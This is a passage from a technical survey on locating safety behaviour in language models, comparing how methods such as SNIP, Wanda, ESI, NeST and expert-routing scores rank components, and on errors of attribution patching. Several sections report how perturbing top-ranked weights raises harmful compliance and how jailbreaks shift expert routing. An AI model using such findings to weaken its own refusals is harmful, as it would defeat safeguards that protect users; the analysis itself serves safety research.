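Here $b_u$ measures how much removing component $u$ disturbs the network, and $\lambda$ limits how strongly any two removals can interact. If all components disturb the network equally, the possible error grows with the square of the number removed. Multipliers from single ablations may therefore work well for choosing five heads but poorly for choosing fifty. To test the choice directly, one can remove the whole selection at once and compare the result with that of removing an equally large selection from another ranking.

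## Ranking weights, neurons and experts by their importance for safety

Published methods for finding the weights, neurons and experts behind safe behaviour differ in which components they rank against each other. Some select the top scores within each weight matrix, so differences in scale between layers can't affect the selection. Others rank the whole model at once. Papers that use the same score sometimes rank it in different ways.

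### Rankings within one matrix

SNIP (weight times gradient) estimates how removing a weight changes the loss on refusals. Wanda estimates a different effect. Setting the weight $W_{ij}$ to zero changes output $i$ of its matrix by $W_{ij}x_j$, where $x_j$ is the input that the weight multiplies. Over many tokens $t$, the norm of that change is

$$\sqrt{\sum_t (W_{ij}\,x_{t,j})^2}=\lvert W_{ij}\rvert\,\lVert x_j\rVert ,$$

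which is the Wanda score. It measures the effect on the matrix's own output and contains no information about whether that output matters for refusal. Two weights in the same row change the same output number, so comparing them is fair. Two weights in different matrices may change an entry of a query and an entry of what the MLP writes into the residual stream, which have different units.

Kim's function-preserving rescaling illustrates the problem. Multiplying a head's value matrix by 4 and dividing its output matrix by 4 raises the Wanda score of every value weight fourfold. The scores of the output weights stay the same, because these weights are four times smaller but their inputs are four times larger. A joint ranking of the two matrices would shift towards the value weights, although the model computes the same function. SNIP scores don't change, so SNIP is safer for comparing matrices,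 though it can still favour small ones.

Wei and colleagues avoided the issue by ranking weights within rows. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes two other methods that select within each matrix. SafeNeuron scores a whole row or column of a weight matrix by how much the model's internal representation changes without it. It takes the top 1,000 in each query, key and value matrix and the top 2,000 in each of two MLP matrices, then keeps those it selects consistently across harmful prompts. NLSR takes the largest 20% of entries in each of the small matrices that LoRA adds to a model.

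For an MLP neuron, the effect of removal on the block's output has a simple form. A neuron with activation $a_i$ and output weights $w_i$ adds $a_i w_i$ to the block's output, and the length of this vector is

$$\lVert a_i w_i\rVert=\lvert a_i\rvert\,\lVert w_i\rVert .$$

The product of a neuron's activation and the norm of its output weights does not change under rescaling, since a neuron with four times the activation and a quarter of the output weights adds the same vector to the residual stream. But later blocks usually add longer vectors, so the product tends to grow with depth. A global ranking by this product would therefore rank neurons in late layers higher for almost any prompt, harmful or not. Dividing the product by the norm of the residual stream at the same layer would give the neuron's relative contribution, which is easier to compare across layers.

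### One ranking for the whole model

The global ranking of Qi and colleagues uses a score called Expected Safety Impact (ESI):

$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i)=\left\lvert\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta_i}\right\rvert .$$

$S$ is the average probability, according to a judge model, that the answers to harmful prompts are safe. A language model picks discrete tokens, and gradients can't pass through that choice, so the researchers replace each token with a soft mixture of tokens. The gradient can then pass from the judge back to the model's weights.

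The factor $\sigma$ is a standard deviation computed from the model checkpoint, and it represents how far fine-tuning would typically move the weight. A single weight has only one value in a checkpoint, so $\sigma$ has to come from a group of weights, presumably the matrix. If so, all weights in a matrix share the same $\sigma$, so ESI ranks them exactly as the raw gradient of $S$ does, and $\sigma$ only affects comparisons between matrices. Using $\sigma$ for these comparisons is sensible because multiplying a value matrix by 4 multiplies its $\sigma$ by 4 and divides its gradients by 4, so the scores don't change. However, a single $\sigma$ can't compensate if each head in the matrix is multiplied by a different factor.

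To test the score, the researchers added random noise to the top-ranked 1% of weights in Llama 3 8B Instruct and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. The rate was 15.3% without noise and 15.6% with noise on randomly chosen weights. It rose to 32.4% when the weights were chosen by the raw gradient of the loss, 36.8% by Wanda, 37.6% by SNIP and 59.1% by ESI. An answer counted as compliance only if the judge gave it the most harmful of five ratings, so nonsense answers would not have raised the rate, and ESI evidently finds weights that matter for refusal.

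How much $\sigma$ contributes to ESI's result is less clear, because ESI also replaces the raw-gradient method's loss with the judge's rating. Running ESI with $\sigma$ fixed at 1 would separate the two changes. The size of the noise also matters. If the noise in each matrix is proportional to $\sigma$, ESI estimates the effect of that noise, but if the noise has the same size everywhere, the raw gradient is the better match. If the comparison ranks Wanda scores over the whole model, as the description suggests, Wanda's weaker result may partly come from mixing matrices with different units.

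Qi and colleagues also swapped the judge model and got nearly the same result (59.3% instead of 59.1%), which is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the particular judge. This check can't detect a scale confound, though, because an unwanted factor specific to a layer is the same for both judges.

In another experiment they trained only the top-ranked 1% of weights of the base version of Llama 3 8B on refusals. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 41.2% to 5.2%, close to the 4.0% they got by training every weight. Training a random 1% lowered it only to 32.7%. But random choice spreads the weights over all matrices in proportion to their size, while ESI concentrates them. In the image classifier discussed earlier, dividing the selection well between layers helped a lot even when the choice within each layer was random, and the same could be true here. A fairer control would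 choose weights at random but take as many from each matrix as ESI does.

### Probe weights standardized within layers

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu et al., 2026) uses linear probes to select MLP neurons for safety training. For each prompt, it records every neuron's highest activation over all tokens. It then trains a probe in each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Each neuron's raw score is its probe weight, which the method converts to a z-score within the layer. In the main experiments, it selects every neuron with a positive weight and a z-score above 3.

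The reason they give is that probe weights differ in scale between layers. If activations in one layer are ten times larger than in another but carry the same information, the probe needs weights a tenth as large to make the same predictions. A single threshold on raw weights would therefore favour layers with small activations, whereas the usual bias is towards layers with large ones. The z-score removes any scale factor that all neurons in a layer share.

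The z-score doesn't remove differences in scale between neurons in the same layer. Suppose we multiply the input weights of one neuron in the MLP's linear branch by 4 and divide its output weights by 4. The model's answers stay the same, but the neuron's activations are four times larger, so the probe can use a weight four times smaller. A neuron with a z-score of 6 would fall to roughly 1.5 and drop out of the selection. Multiplying each probe weight by the standard deviation of its neuron's activations, or standardizing the activations before training the probe, would correct this.

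Even pure noise produces some high z-scores, so the threshold also works as a loose quota. A layer of 10,000 neurons with normally distributed probe weights would have about 13 neurons above it. A layer of that size would have many more only if its distribution had a longer upper tail. The number of neurons selected per layer therefore depends on the shape of the distribution and is a poor measure of how much the layer contributes to safety.

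Training the selected neurons reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) from 44.5% to 1.1% across ten text models. With a threshold of 2, the rate fell to 0.54%, and with a threshold of 4, to 3.7%. All three versions include the standardization, so these results don't show whether it helps.

| Method | Score | Components that compete | Can one layer get more than another? |
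|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | weight times gradient | weights in the same row or matrix | no |
| Wanda | weight times input norm | weights in the same row or matrix | no |
| SafeNeuron | change in the representation on removal | rows or columns of the same matrix | only if its top list varies less between prompts |
| NLSR | absolute value of a LoRA weight | weights in the same matrix | no |
| ESI | gradient times standard deviation | all weights in the model | yes |
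| NeST | z-score of the probe weight within a layer | all MLP neurons, through one threshold | yes, if its scores have a longer upper tail |

The entries for SNIP and Wanda describe their use by Wei and colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

### Do different prompts select the same weights?

If some weights are responsible for safety, a method should find them whichever harmful prompts it uses. Li and colleagues ran each method on ten sets of harmful prompts and measured overlap as the number of components selected with all ten sets divided by the number selected with at least one. They repeated the measurement after removing every component that the same method also selects for ordinary instructions.

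| Method | Overlap of ten selections | After removing components for ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different shares of selected weights. The overlaps are far above chance, since practically no weight would appear in all ten selections if a method picked 1% of the weights at random each time. But the overlaps are low for a region that is supposed to be a fixed part of the model. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't identify a stable safety region, and leave open whether one exists.

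Differences in scale between layers can't explain the low overlap, because all four methods select within each matrix. Scale may well explain some of the overlap that remains. Wanda multiplies a weight's absolute value, which is the same for every set of prompts, by an input norm, which varies. A score that used only the absolute value would have an overlap of 1 and contain no information about safety. This is probably part of why Wanda looks more stable than SNIP, whose gradients depend on the prompts throughout. Wanda's overlap drops after the removal step, which fits this explanation, since large weights with large inputs should also rank high for ordinary instructions.

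NLSR's near-zero overlap on one model, Mistral 7B, may have a related cause. A LoRA update is the product of two matrices, and many different pairs have the same product. Two training runs could make almost the same change to the model even if the largest entries of those matrices are in different places.

The selections also depend on the prompts. When each prompt set covered a single type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, sets with more similar meanings gave more similar SNIP and Wanda selections (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). This relationship was weaker for SafeNeuron (0.12 to 0.28).

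Behrouzi and colleagues report much higher stability for NeST. Its selections overlapped by 90.2% on average between two sets of harmful prompts. However, an overlap of two selections isn't comparable with an overlap of ten. Suppose there is a fixed pool of candidate neurons and each selection includes each of them independently with probability $p$. Then

$$\text{overlap of two}=\frac{p^2}{1-(1-p)^2}=\frac{p}{2-p},\qquad \text{overlap of ten}=\frac{p^{10}}{1-(1-p)^{10}} .$$

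An overlap of 0.902 between two selections gives $p\approx0.95$, and therefore an overlap of about 0.59 among ten selections, which is in the range of Wanda and SafeNeuron. In practice, some components are probably selected nearly every time and others only sometimes, so the true overlap among ten could be higher.

In NeST, training the probe on the same prompts with a different random seed gave selections that overlapped by 76.8% on average, which is, oddly, less than when the harmful prompts were changed. If the comparison of prompt sets kept the seed fixed, as its description suggests, both probes started from the same random weights, and any trace of those weights left after training would increase the overlap between their selections.

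Li and colleagues compare prompts within each method, but they don't compare the methods with each other. That comparison would be difficult because one method selects single weights, another selects rows and columns, and a third selects entries of LoRA matrices.

### Experts that jailbreaks activate

Experts allow a score that doesn't depend on activation size at all, because a model either uses an expert for a token or doesn't. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, pair harmful requests that the model refuses with jailbreak versions of the same requests that it answers. An expert's score is the difference in how often the model uses it:

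$$\Delta_{\ell,e}=P(\text{expert active}\mid\text{jailbreak})-P(\text{expert active}\mid\text{plain request}).$$

They use the score to choose which experts to train on refusals. OLMoE, one of their models, has 16 layers with 64 experts each, 1,024 in total. For each batch of prompts, they choose the 128 experts with the highest scores, regardless of layer.

Of the experts selected in at least one batch, between 86.4% and 95.8% were in the first four layers, depending on the type of jailbreak, and none were in the last eleven. When the researchers instead averaged each expert's score over the batches and then took the top 128, every layer had between 4 and 12 of the selected experts. An even spread would give each layer 8, and the first four layers had slightly fewer than that.

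Differences in variance can produce this contrast even if no layer has higher scores on average. Suppose the experts' long-run average scores range from 0 to 0.03 in every layer. In any given batch, each score is randomly above or below its average, by 0.05 in the first four layers and by 0.01 in the other twelve. The first four layers contain 256 experts, and in a typical batch about half of them score between 0.05 and 0.08. No expert in the later layers can score above 0.04. The early experts with high scores therefore fill the whole list, but a different set of about 128 has high scores in each batch. The fluctuations cancel over many batches, so a ranking by average score spreads the selection evenly across layers.

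In general, if an expert's score has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ across batches and is normally distributed, the chance that it exceeds the cut-off $t$ in one batch is

$$P(\Delta>t)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $t$ is well above $\mu$, this chance depends strongly on $s$. The standard deviation of an average over $B$ batches is only $s/\sqrt B$, so variance matters much less there.

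Liang and colleagues infer the same explanation from the contrast between the two rankings. Their counts support it, because the total over all batches would have stayed at 128 if every batch had selected the same experts, but it was between 234 and 265. The percentages imply that at least 202 of these were among the 256 experts in the first four layers, so the method selected most of the experts there in at least one batch. The set can fairly be described as "early layers", but it hardly singles out particular experts.

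A third ranking could divide each expert's average score by its standard error, to find the experts whose scores are most reliably above zero. In the invented example, after 100 batches, an early expert and a late expert both have an average of 0.02, but the standard error is 0.005 for the early expert and 0.001 for the late one. Their ratios are 4 and 20, so the later layers would now rank first. The three rankings measure how much an expert stands out in a single batch, how large its average difference is, and how consistently it differs.

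Some of the variance may be sampling noise. If each prompt uses an expert with probability $p$, the difference in usage rate between two groups of $n$ prompts has a variance of about $2p(1-p)/n$. With eight prompts in each group, the standard deviation is 0.25 for an expert that half the prompts use and 0.07 for one that 2% use. A layer whose experts are used at rates nearer 50% would then have more extreme scores from noise alone. The early layers' scores may also reflect wording, because jailbreaks change the surface of a request, for instance by reversing characters or wrapping it in a story. Testing harmless requests rewritten in the same styles would show whether they do.

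Confining the selection to a few layers also raises the overlap expected by chance. The experts selected for different types of jailbreak overlapped by 31% to 38% (shared experts divided by all experts in either set). Liang and colleagues compare this with about 7%, the expected overlap of two random sets of 128 from 1,024 experts. But two random sets of 128 from the 256 experts in the first four layers would overlap by about 33%. If the sets came from single batches, the observed overlap is about what concentration in the early layers would produce by itself. If they came from averaged scores, which are spread over all layers, 7% is the right baseline and the overlap is well above chance.

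Changing the model's weights gives stronger evidence. After training, restoring the selected experts to their original weights reduced the share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while restoring an equal number of random experts left it at 92%. Copying only the trained experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%. These results establish that the improvement is in the trained experts. They are weaker evidence that these were the right experts to choose, because about three quarters of all experts were never trained, and restoring those changes nothing. The paper also says the selected experts make up 10–15% of every layer, which is inconsistent with selecting none from the last eleven layers. Training random experts from the same layers would be a better control for both the choice of experts and the choice of layers.

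### The dispute over safety-critical layers

Researchers have located safety in early, middle and late layers. Some of these findings don't conflict, because the scores measure different things in different models, but differences in scale between layers could explain part of the disagreement.

The case for middle layers rests partly on SafeLayer, a method that Li and colleagues tried to reproduce. It first compares the direction of the residual stream at the last token for pairs of prompts. In early layers, a harmless and a harmful prompt are about as similar as two harmless ones. In the middle layers, the mixed pairs become less similar than the harmless pairs, and this gap later levels off. Li and colleagues found this pattern in four models with ten sets of harmful prompts, so it is robust. Angles don't depend directly on vector length, but the stream's growth still affects them because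 the same added vector turns a long stream less than a short one. Later blocks could therefore keep adding information about harmfulness without widening the gap much, unless they write longer vectors.

SafeLayer then tries to find the exact boundaries by multiplying all the weights in a range of layers by a constant and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce this step. In Llama 2 the count peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 or 29, and different sets of questions gave different results. The intervention also isn't equally strong in every layer. With the constant of 0.8 used for Phi-3, the value and output matrices both shrink, so if the attention weights don't change, a head's output falls to at most $0.8^2=0.64$ of its length. The effect on the residual stream depends on how long the output was relative to the stream.

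Qi and colleagues, who point to middle-layer value matrices in dense models and to late-layer experts in mixture-of-experts models, add up the ESI scores in each layer, so the number of weights can influence comparisons between modules. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has about 47 billion weights and uses 13 billion for each token, with two of eight experts active per layer. If $E$ is the number of weights in the experts and $A$ the number in everything else,

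$$A+E=47,\qquad A+\tfrac{2}{8}E=13,$$

which gives $E\approx45$ billion. Experts hold about 96% of the weights and would dominate most sums, whatever the score measured. This can't explain why late experts score higher than early ones, since all layers are the same size. Nor does it explain the result for dense models such as Llama 3 8B, where the value matrices are among the smallest.

Gradient size is a more serious alternative explanation, because value matrices in such models receive the summed gradients of several query heads and so might score high for any behaviour. It explains the trend with depth less well. Gradients in today's standard architecture often shrink with depth, which would favour early layers, but Qi and colleagues found that scores peaked in the middle or final layers. The noise experiment confirms that the top-ranked weights matter, but it treats them as one group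 and doesn't compare layers.

Qi and colleagues find safety-relevant experts in late layers, and Liang and colleagues find them in early layers. These results don't directly contradict each other, because ESI estimates where changing the weights would affect safety most, while the activation difference measures where jailbreaks change the routing. An expert can matter for refusal even if the model uses it equally often with and without a jailbreak.

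*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier layers matter more for learning from harmful examples. Its evidence comes from attention sinks, the tokens that receive most of the attention. For each head, the paper measures the average attention to the sink token on harmful requests, once with harmful answers and once with refusals. The difference is the head's sink divergence. When the divergences are added up within each layer, the sums are larger in earlier layers.

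Attention weights always lie between 0 and 1, so the size of the residual stream doesn't enter this score directly. Differences between heads can still be misleading. If $\alpha$ is the attention to the sink and $u$ its score before the conversion into proportions, then with the other tokens' scores fixed

$$\frac{\partial\alpha}{\partial u}=\alpha(1-\alpha).$$

The same small change in $u$ moves $\alpha$ about 25 times as far in a head with $\alpha=0.5$ as in one with $\alpha=0.99$. A layer could therefore have a large total divergence because its heads have $\alpha$ near 0.5. Measuring the difference in $u$, or dividing each head's divergence by its usual variation between prompts, would help to show whether this is the reason.

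The sign of the divergence is safer to compare than its size, because multiplying by a positive factor doesn't change the sign. Liu and colleagues use the sign in their defence, penalizing positive divergence in every head during fine-tuning. On Llama 3 8B, this reduced the share of harmful answers to 8.9%, compared with 27.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Because the penalty covers all layers, its success isn't evidence that early layers in particular matter for safety. Their experiment with switching off heads would be more direct evidence, but they report in one passage that harmful answers became rarer without the heads with positive divergence, and in another that they became more common.

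| Claim | How scale could produce it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers separate harmful from harmless prompts (SafeLayer) | a longer stream turns less, which could flatten the later part of the curve | the pattern holds for ten sets of prompts; the exact boundaries don't |
| Value matrices in middle layers matter most in dense models (Qi and colleagues) | value matrices may have large gradients for any behaviour | noise on the top-ranked weights weakens refusal, but the test doesn't separate layers |
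| Late experts matter most in mixture-of-experts models (Qi and colleagues) | the number of weights favours experts, though not late ones | the same noise test |
| Jailbreaks mainly affect early experts (Liang and colleagues) | early scores vary more between batches | averaging the scores removes the concentration |
| Early layers matter most for learning harmful answers (Liu and colleagues) | heads differ in how far their attention can move | the sums by layer can't distinguish the explanations |

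One inexpensive check applies to most of these claims. Researchers can compute the same score for an unrelated behaviour, such as answering arithmetic questions, and divide:

$$r_\ell=\frac{s_\ell^{\text{safety}}}{s_\ell^{\text{control}}}=\frac{c_\ell\,q_\ell^{\text{safety}}}{c_\ell\,q_\ell^{\text{control}}}.$$

The unwanted factor $c_\ell$ cancels in the ratio if it is the same for both behaviours. If the middle layers stand out equally for refusal and arithmetic, the ratio will be flat, and the original peak is not evidence of a special role in safety. A flat ratio wouldn't prove that these layers are unimportant for refusal, since both behaviours may depend on them. Removing components of the same kind from each layer and measuring refusals and arithmetic separately would show whether they do.

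## Attributing behaviour to components with gradients and patching

Activation patching and its fast estimate, attribution patching, give scores in the units of the output, but the estimate's error can be much larger in some layers than in others.

### From patching to a gradient estimate

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains activation patching with two prompts for GPT-2 small. In both, John and Mary go to the store. The clean prompt ends with John giving the bag to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, so the right word is "John". Let $M$ be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt, replace one head's activation with its activation from the clean run, let the later layers compute as usual, and measure how much $M$ rises. Because the prompts differ only in one name, the test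 isolates how the model picks the name from how it handles the grammar. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for the method.

Activation patching takes one run per component, which adds up quickly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. To derive the faster estimate, write $\delta=\tilde h-h$ for the difference between the substitute $\tilde h$ and the component's original activation $h$. The true effect is

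$$\Delta = M(h+\delta)-M(h).$$

A first-order Taylor expansion around $h$ replaces $M$ by a straight line:

$$M(h+\delta)\approx M(h)+\nabla M(h)\cdot\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\approx\nabla M(h)\cdot\delta .$$

One run on each prompt gives the activation differences of all components, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. (The Taylor score for pruning uses the same expansion with zero as the substitute.)

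Activation size cancels in this score, as it does in other products of a quantity and its gradient. A change of units that makes $\delta$ larger by a factor $c$ makes the gradient smaller by the same factor. The score at every layer is an estimated change in $M$.

The number of parts in a block can still distort a comparison. Because the estimate is linear, the signed scores of a block's parts add up to the block's score. Absolute scores don't cancel, so summing them tends to favour an MLP with thousands of neurons over an attention block with 32 heads.

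Averaging over prompts creates a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair of prompts before averaging, so a component with effects of 1 and −1 scores 1 instead of 0. This helps find components that matter only for some prompts, but it also raises the scores of layers whose effects vary more from prompt to prompt.

### Where the linear estimate fails

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the estimate as

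$$\Delta-\nabla M(h)\cdot\delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta+\Phi(\delta),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ and $\Phi$ contains the higher-order terms. A change of units doesn't affect this error either, because $H$ shrinks by $c^2$ when $\delta$ grows by $c$. The error depends on how far the patch moves the model along a curve that the gradient treats as straight.

Normalization is one source of curvature. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and $M$ is its second entry after a step that divides the stream by its length. A patch that adds (0, 1) raises $M$ by 0.0995, close to the gradient estimate of 0.1. Adding (0, 10) raises $M$ by 0.71, but the estimate is 1. For (0, 100), the true effect is just under 1 and the estimate is 10. If the stream were (100, 0), adding (0, 10) would again raise $M$ by 0.0995, with an estimate of 0.1. The accuracy of the estimate in this example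 depends on the length of the change relative to the length of the stream.

Nanda found that in GPT-2 small, attribution patching approximated activation patching well for head outputs and most block outputs, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. The first MLP adds its output when the stream contains little else, so that output is a large part of the stream.

The gradient estimate for patching the whole stream can be wrong even in the last layers, which surprised Nanda. Suppose a patch changes the stream from (10, 0) to (6, 8), and $M$ is now the first entry divided by the length. $M$ falls from 1 to 0.6, but the gradient at (10, 0) is zero, because a small step along the stream changes only its length and a small step to the side barely changes $M$. The estimate is therefore 0 instead of −0.4. Nanda suggests treating the length as a constant when computing the gradient.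 Here that gives $-4/10=-0.4$, which is exactly right because both vectors have length 10. Kramár and colleagues expect this change to help most when patching the stream, since clean and patched streams tend to have similar lengths but different directions.

The softmax, which converts attention scores into weights, causes larger errors. With the other tokens' scores fixed, a token's weight is $\alpha=1/(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is its score relative to theirs. The curve is saturated, or nearly flat, when $\alpha$ is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a patch raises $u$ from −7 to 3, so that the token goes from receiving almost none of the head's attention to receiving almost all of it. The weight rises by 0.95. The slope at −7 is about 0.0009, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 0.009, about a hundred times too small. For the reverse patch, from 3 to −7, it predicts a fall of 0.45.

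Kramár and colleagues found many components of this kind among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B. Their method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation that follows them.

AtP* also addresses cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later blocks. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP* zeroes the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so a chance cancellation in one of them matters less. Cancellation can hide components in early layers but not in the last block, because no blocks come after it.

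### Integrated gradients

The usual repair is to measure the gradient at several points between the two activations. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$\Delta=\int_0^1\nabla M(h+t\,\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt .$$

This is exact, however curved $M$ is, as long as it is smooth along the path. In practice, integrated gradients replaces the integral by an average over a limited number of steps. For the attention weight in the example, the estimates are:

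| Method | Estimated rise in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 0.009 |
| Gradient at the end | 0.45 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 1.05 |
| Average of ten gradients along the path | 0.95 |
| True rise | 0.95 |

A single gradient at the midpoint estimates the effect of patching fairly well. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also reports that midpoint gradients came close to the true effect of patching the whole state.

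Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared gradient scores for the input tokens of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They set the vectors of either the highest-scoring tokens or all the others to zero and measured the probability of the right answer. They then combined the two tests into one result, where higher is better. On questions about a text, the plain gradient got −3, random choice 2, input times gradient 29 and integrated gradients 62. The gaps were much smaller on fact completion, where the plain gradient got 11, random choice and input times gradient both got 9, and integrated gradients got 15. Multiplying by the input doesn't guarantee a good estimate, because setting a token's vector to zero removes its whole stream at that point, which is about as large a change as a patch can make.

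Integrated gradients for each component separately is expensive, because every component has its own path. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task with an 8-billion-parameter model. A cheaper version, EAP-IG, moves all the input tokens gradually from one prompt to the other and reads every component's gradient along the way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the formula as

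$$\hat\Delta=\delta\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\right|_{\,z'+\frac km(z-z')},$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the token vectors of the two prompts. Because everything else in the model changes along this path too, the result no longer has to match the effect of patching one component alone, even with many steps.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) used such scores to select connections between components and tested how much of the model's behaviour the selected connections preserved. On the task with two names, activation patching passed 0.8, where 1 means full preservation, while attribution patching and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6. On other tasks, such as matching a verb to its subject, EAP-IG did much better than attribution patching. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that EAP-GP, a newer variant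 designed to avoid saturation, did worse than EAP-IG on both tasks and both models it tested.

### Errors in real models

Kramár and colleagues tested how well attribution patching ranks components, not how accurately it estimates their effects. Zhang and Wang measured the size of the estimation errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table shows the lowest and highest errors among the models they tested. Its second column covers fewer models.

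| Task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 15–22% | 3–17% |
| Producing a number larger than a given one | 7–44% | 25–33% |
| Completing a fact | 42–69% | 32–64% |

The errors on facts are odd, because integrated gradients should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. Zhang and Wang's correction, which adds the second-derivative term at five points along the path, should approach it too. The two methods differed by less than one percentage point on all three models where they tried both on facts, so taking more steps probably wouldn't help much. The errors may arise because the gradient and the measured patch describe slightly different interventions.

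Attribution patching can still rank components usefully when it gets the sizes of their effects wrong. For Gemma-2-2B on facts, its error was 52%, but its ranking of the heads agreed fairly well with that from activation patching (Kendall rank correlation of 0.72). The errors matter more when researchers keep only the highest-ranked components. In GPT-2, attribution patching understates the effect of one layer 4 head on the choice of name by a factor of 4.4, and ranks the head 27th when its true effect ranks 7th.

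These errors differ between layers, and no simple correction for depth would remove them. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found the largest errors in layers 11 to 15, which contribute most to choosing the name. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that controls robots. For most changes to the instructions, attribution patching agreed reasonably well with activation patching in early layers but increasingly understated the effects in later ones. Over all measurements, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.10, which is not statistically significant.

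Averaging over more prompts may not remove the errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign, and that each component's error tends to recur on other prompts of the same task. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. These patterns make it possible to correct the estimates. Measuring a few components exactly and shifting the other estimates by the median error reduced the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same compute to check the highest scores. Learning each head's average error from earlier prompts instead reduced the error in its estimated average effect on facts by 75% to 79%.

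Comparing whole layers often doesn't require estimation. A 32-layer model has 64 attention and MLP blocks, so measuring every block's true effect takes 64 runs per pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary activation patching for components this large, because there are few of them and the linear estimate is least reliable for them.

### Attention weights and vector lengths

An attention weight is only one of two factors that determine how much a token contributes to a head's output, so comparing weights alone can mislead, even though they always lie between 0 and 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) points out that the other factor is the length of $f(x_s)$, the value vector of token $s$ after multiplication by the head's output matrix. With an attention weight of $\alpha_{ts}$, token $s$ contributes a vector of length $\alpha_{ts}\lVert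 f(x_s)\rVert$ to the head's output for token $t$. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 therefore contributes less (0.08) than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 (0.4).

They measured both factors in BERT, a 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads give very large weights to a special token that marks the end of a passage, but this token's vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger (rank correlation −0.69), so it contributed little. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary words. Frequent words also had shorter vectors, although the model did not give them systematically smaller or larger weights.

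This is a scale confound because the score omits the length of the token's vector. Attention to a token with a short vector can still have a large indirect effect, because the weights sum to one. If its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the weights on all other tokens fall to a fifth of what they were. The attention to sink tokens that Liu and colleagues added up may therefore reflect how much the heads' output has shrunk rather than how much information they take from the sink.

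Attention weights alone may be enough when special tokens aren't involved. Jantsch and colleagues removed only ordinary text in their test, and the average attention weight scored 72 on questions about a text and 19 on facts, higher than integrated gradients on both. That fits the BERT results, where weight and length offset each other mainly for special tokens and punctuation.

The length $\alpha_{ts}\lVert f(x_s)\rVert$ can be used to compare tokens within one head. Kim's rescaling of the value and output matrices doesn't affect it, because $f$ includes both. Between layers, it has the same weakness as other activation norms, since later blocks often write longer vectors. The dot product of the contribution with the gradient, $\alpha_{ts}\,f(x_s)\cdot\nabla M$, instead estimates the contribution's effect on the output.

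### Gradient norms against ablation

Some studies rank components by gradient size alone, without the activation difference that cancels the units. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested such a ranking on small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each had four layers, numbered 0 to 3, with four heads and one MLP per layer, or 20 components in total. Ye trained the models on lists of 3 to 7 numbers and tested them on lists of 8 to 11.

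For component $i$ with $N_i$ parameters, the score was

$$G_i=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\lVert\nabla_{W_i}L_b\rVert_F}{\sqrt{N_i}},$$

averaged over $B=50$ batches and restricted to value and output matrices. Ye compared it with the loss of accuracy after replacing the component's output by its average. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal, averaged over nine trained models, but only 0.27 for sorting, over ten. Individual sorting models ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs by zero gave similar averages of 0.73 and 0.34.

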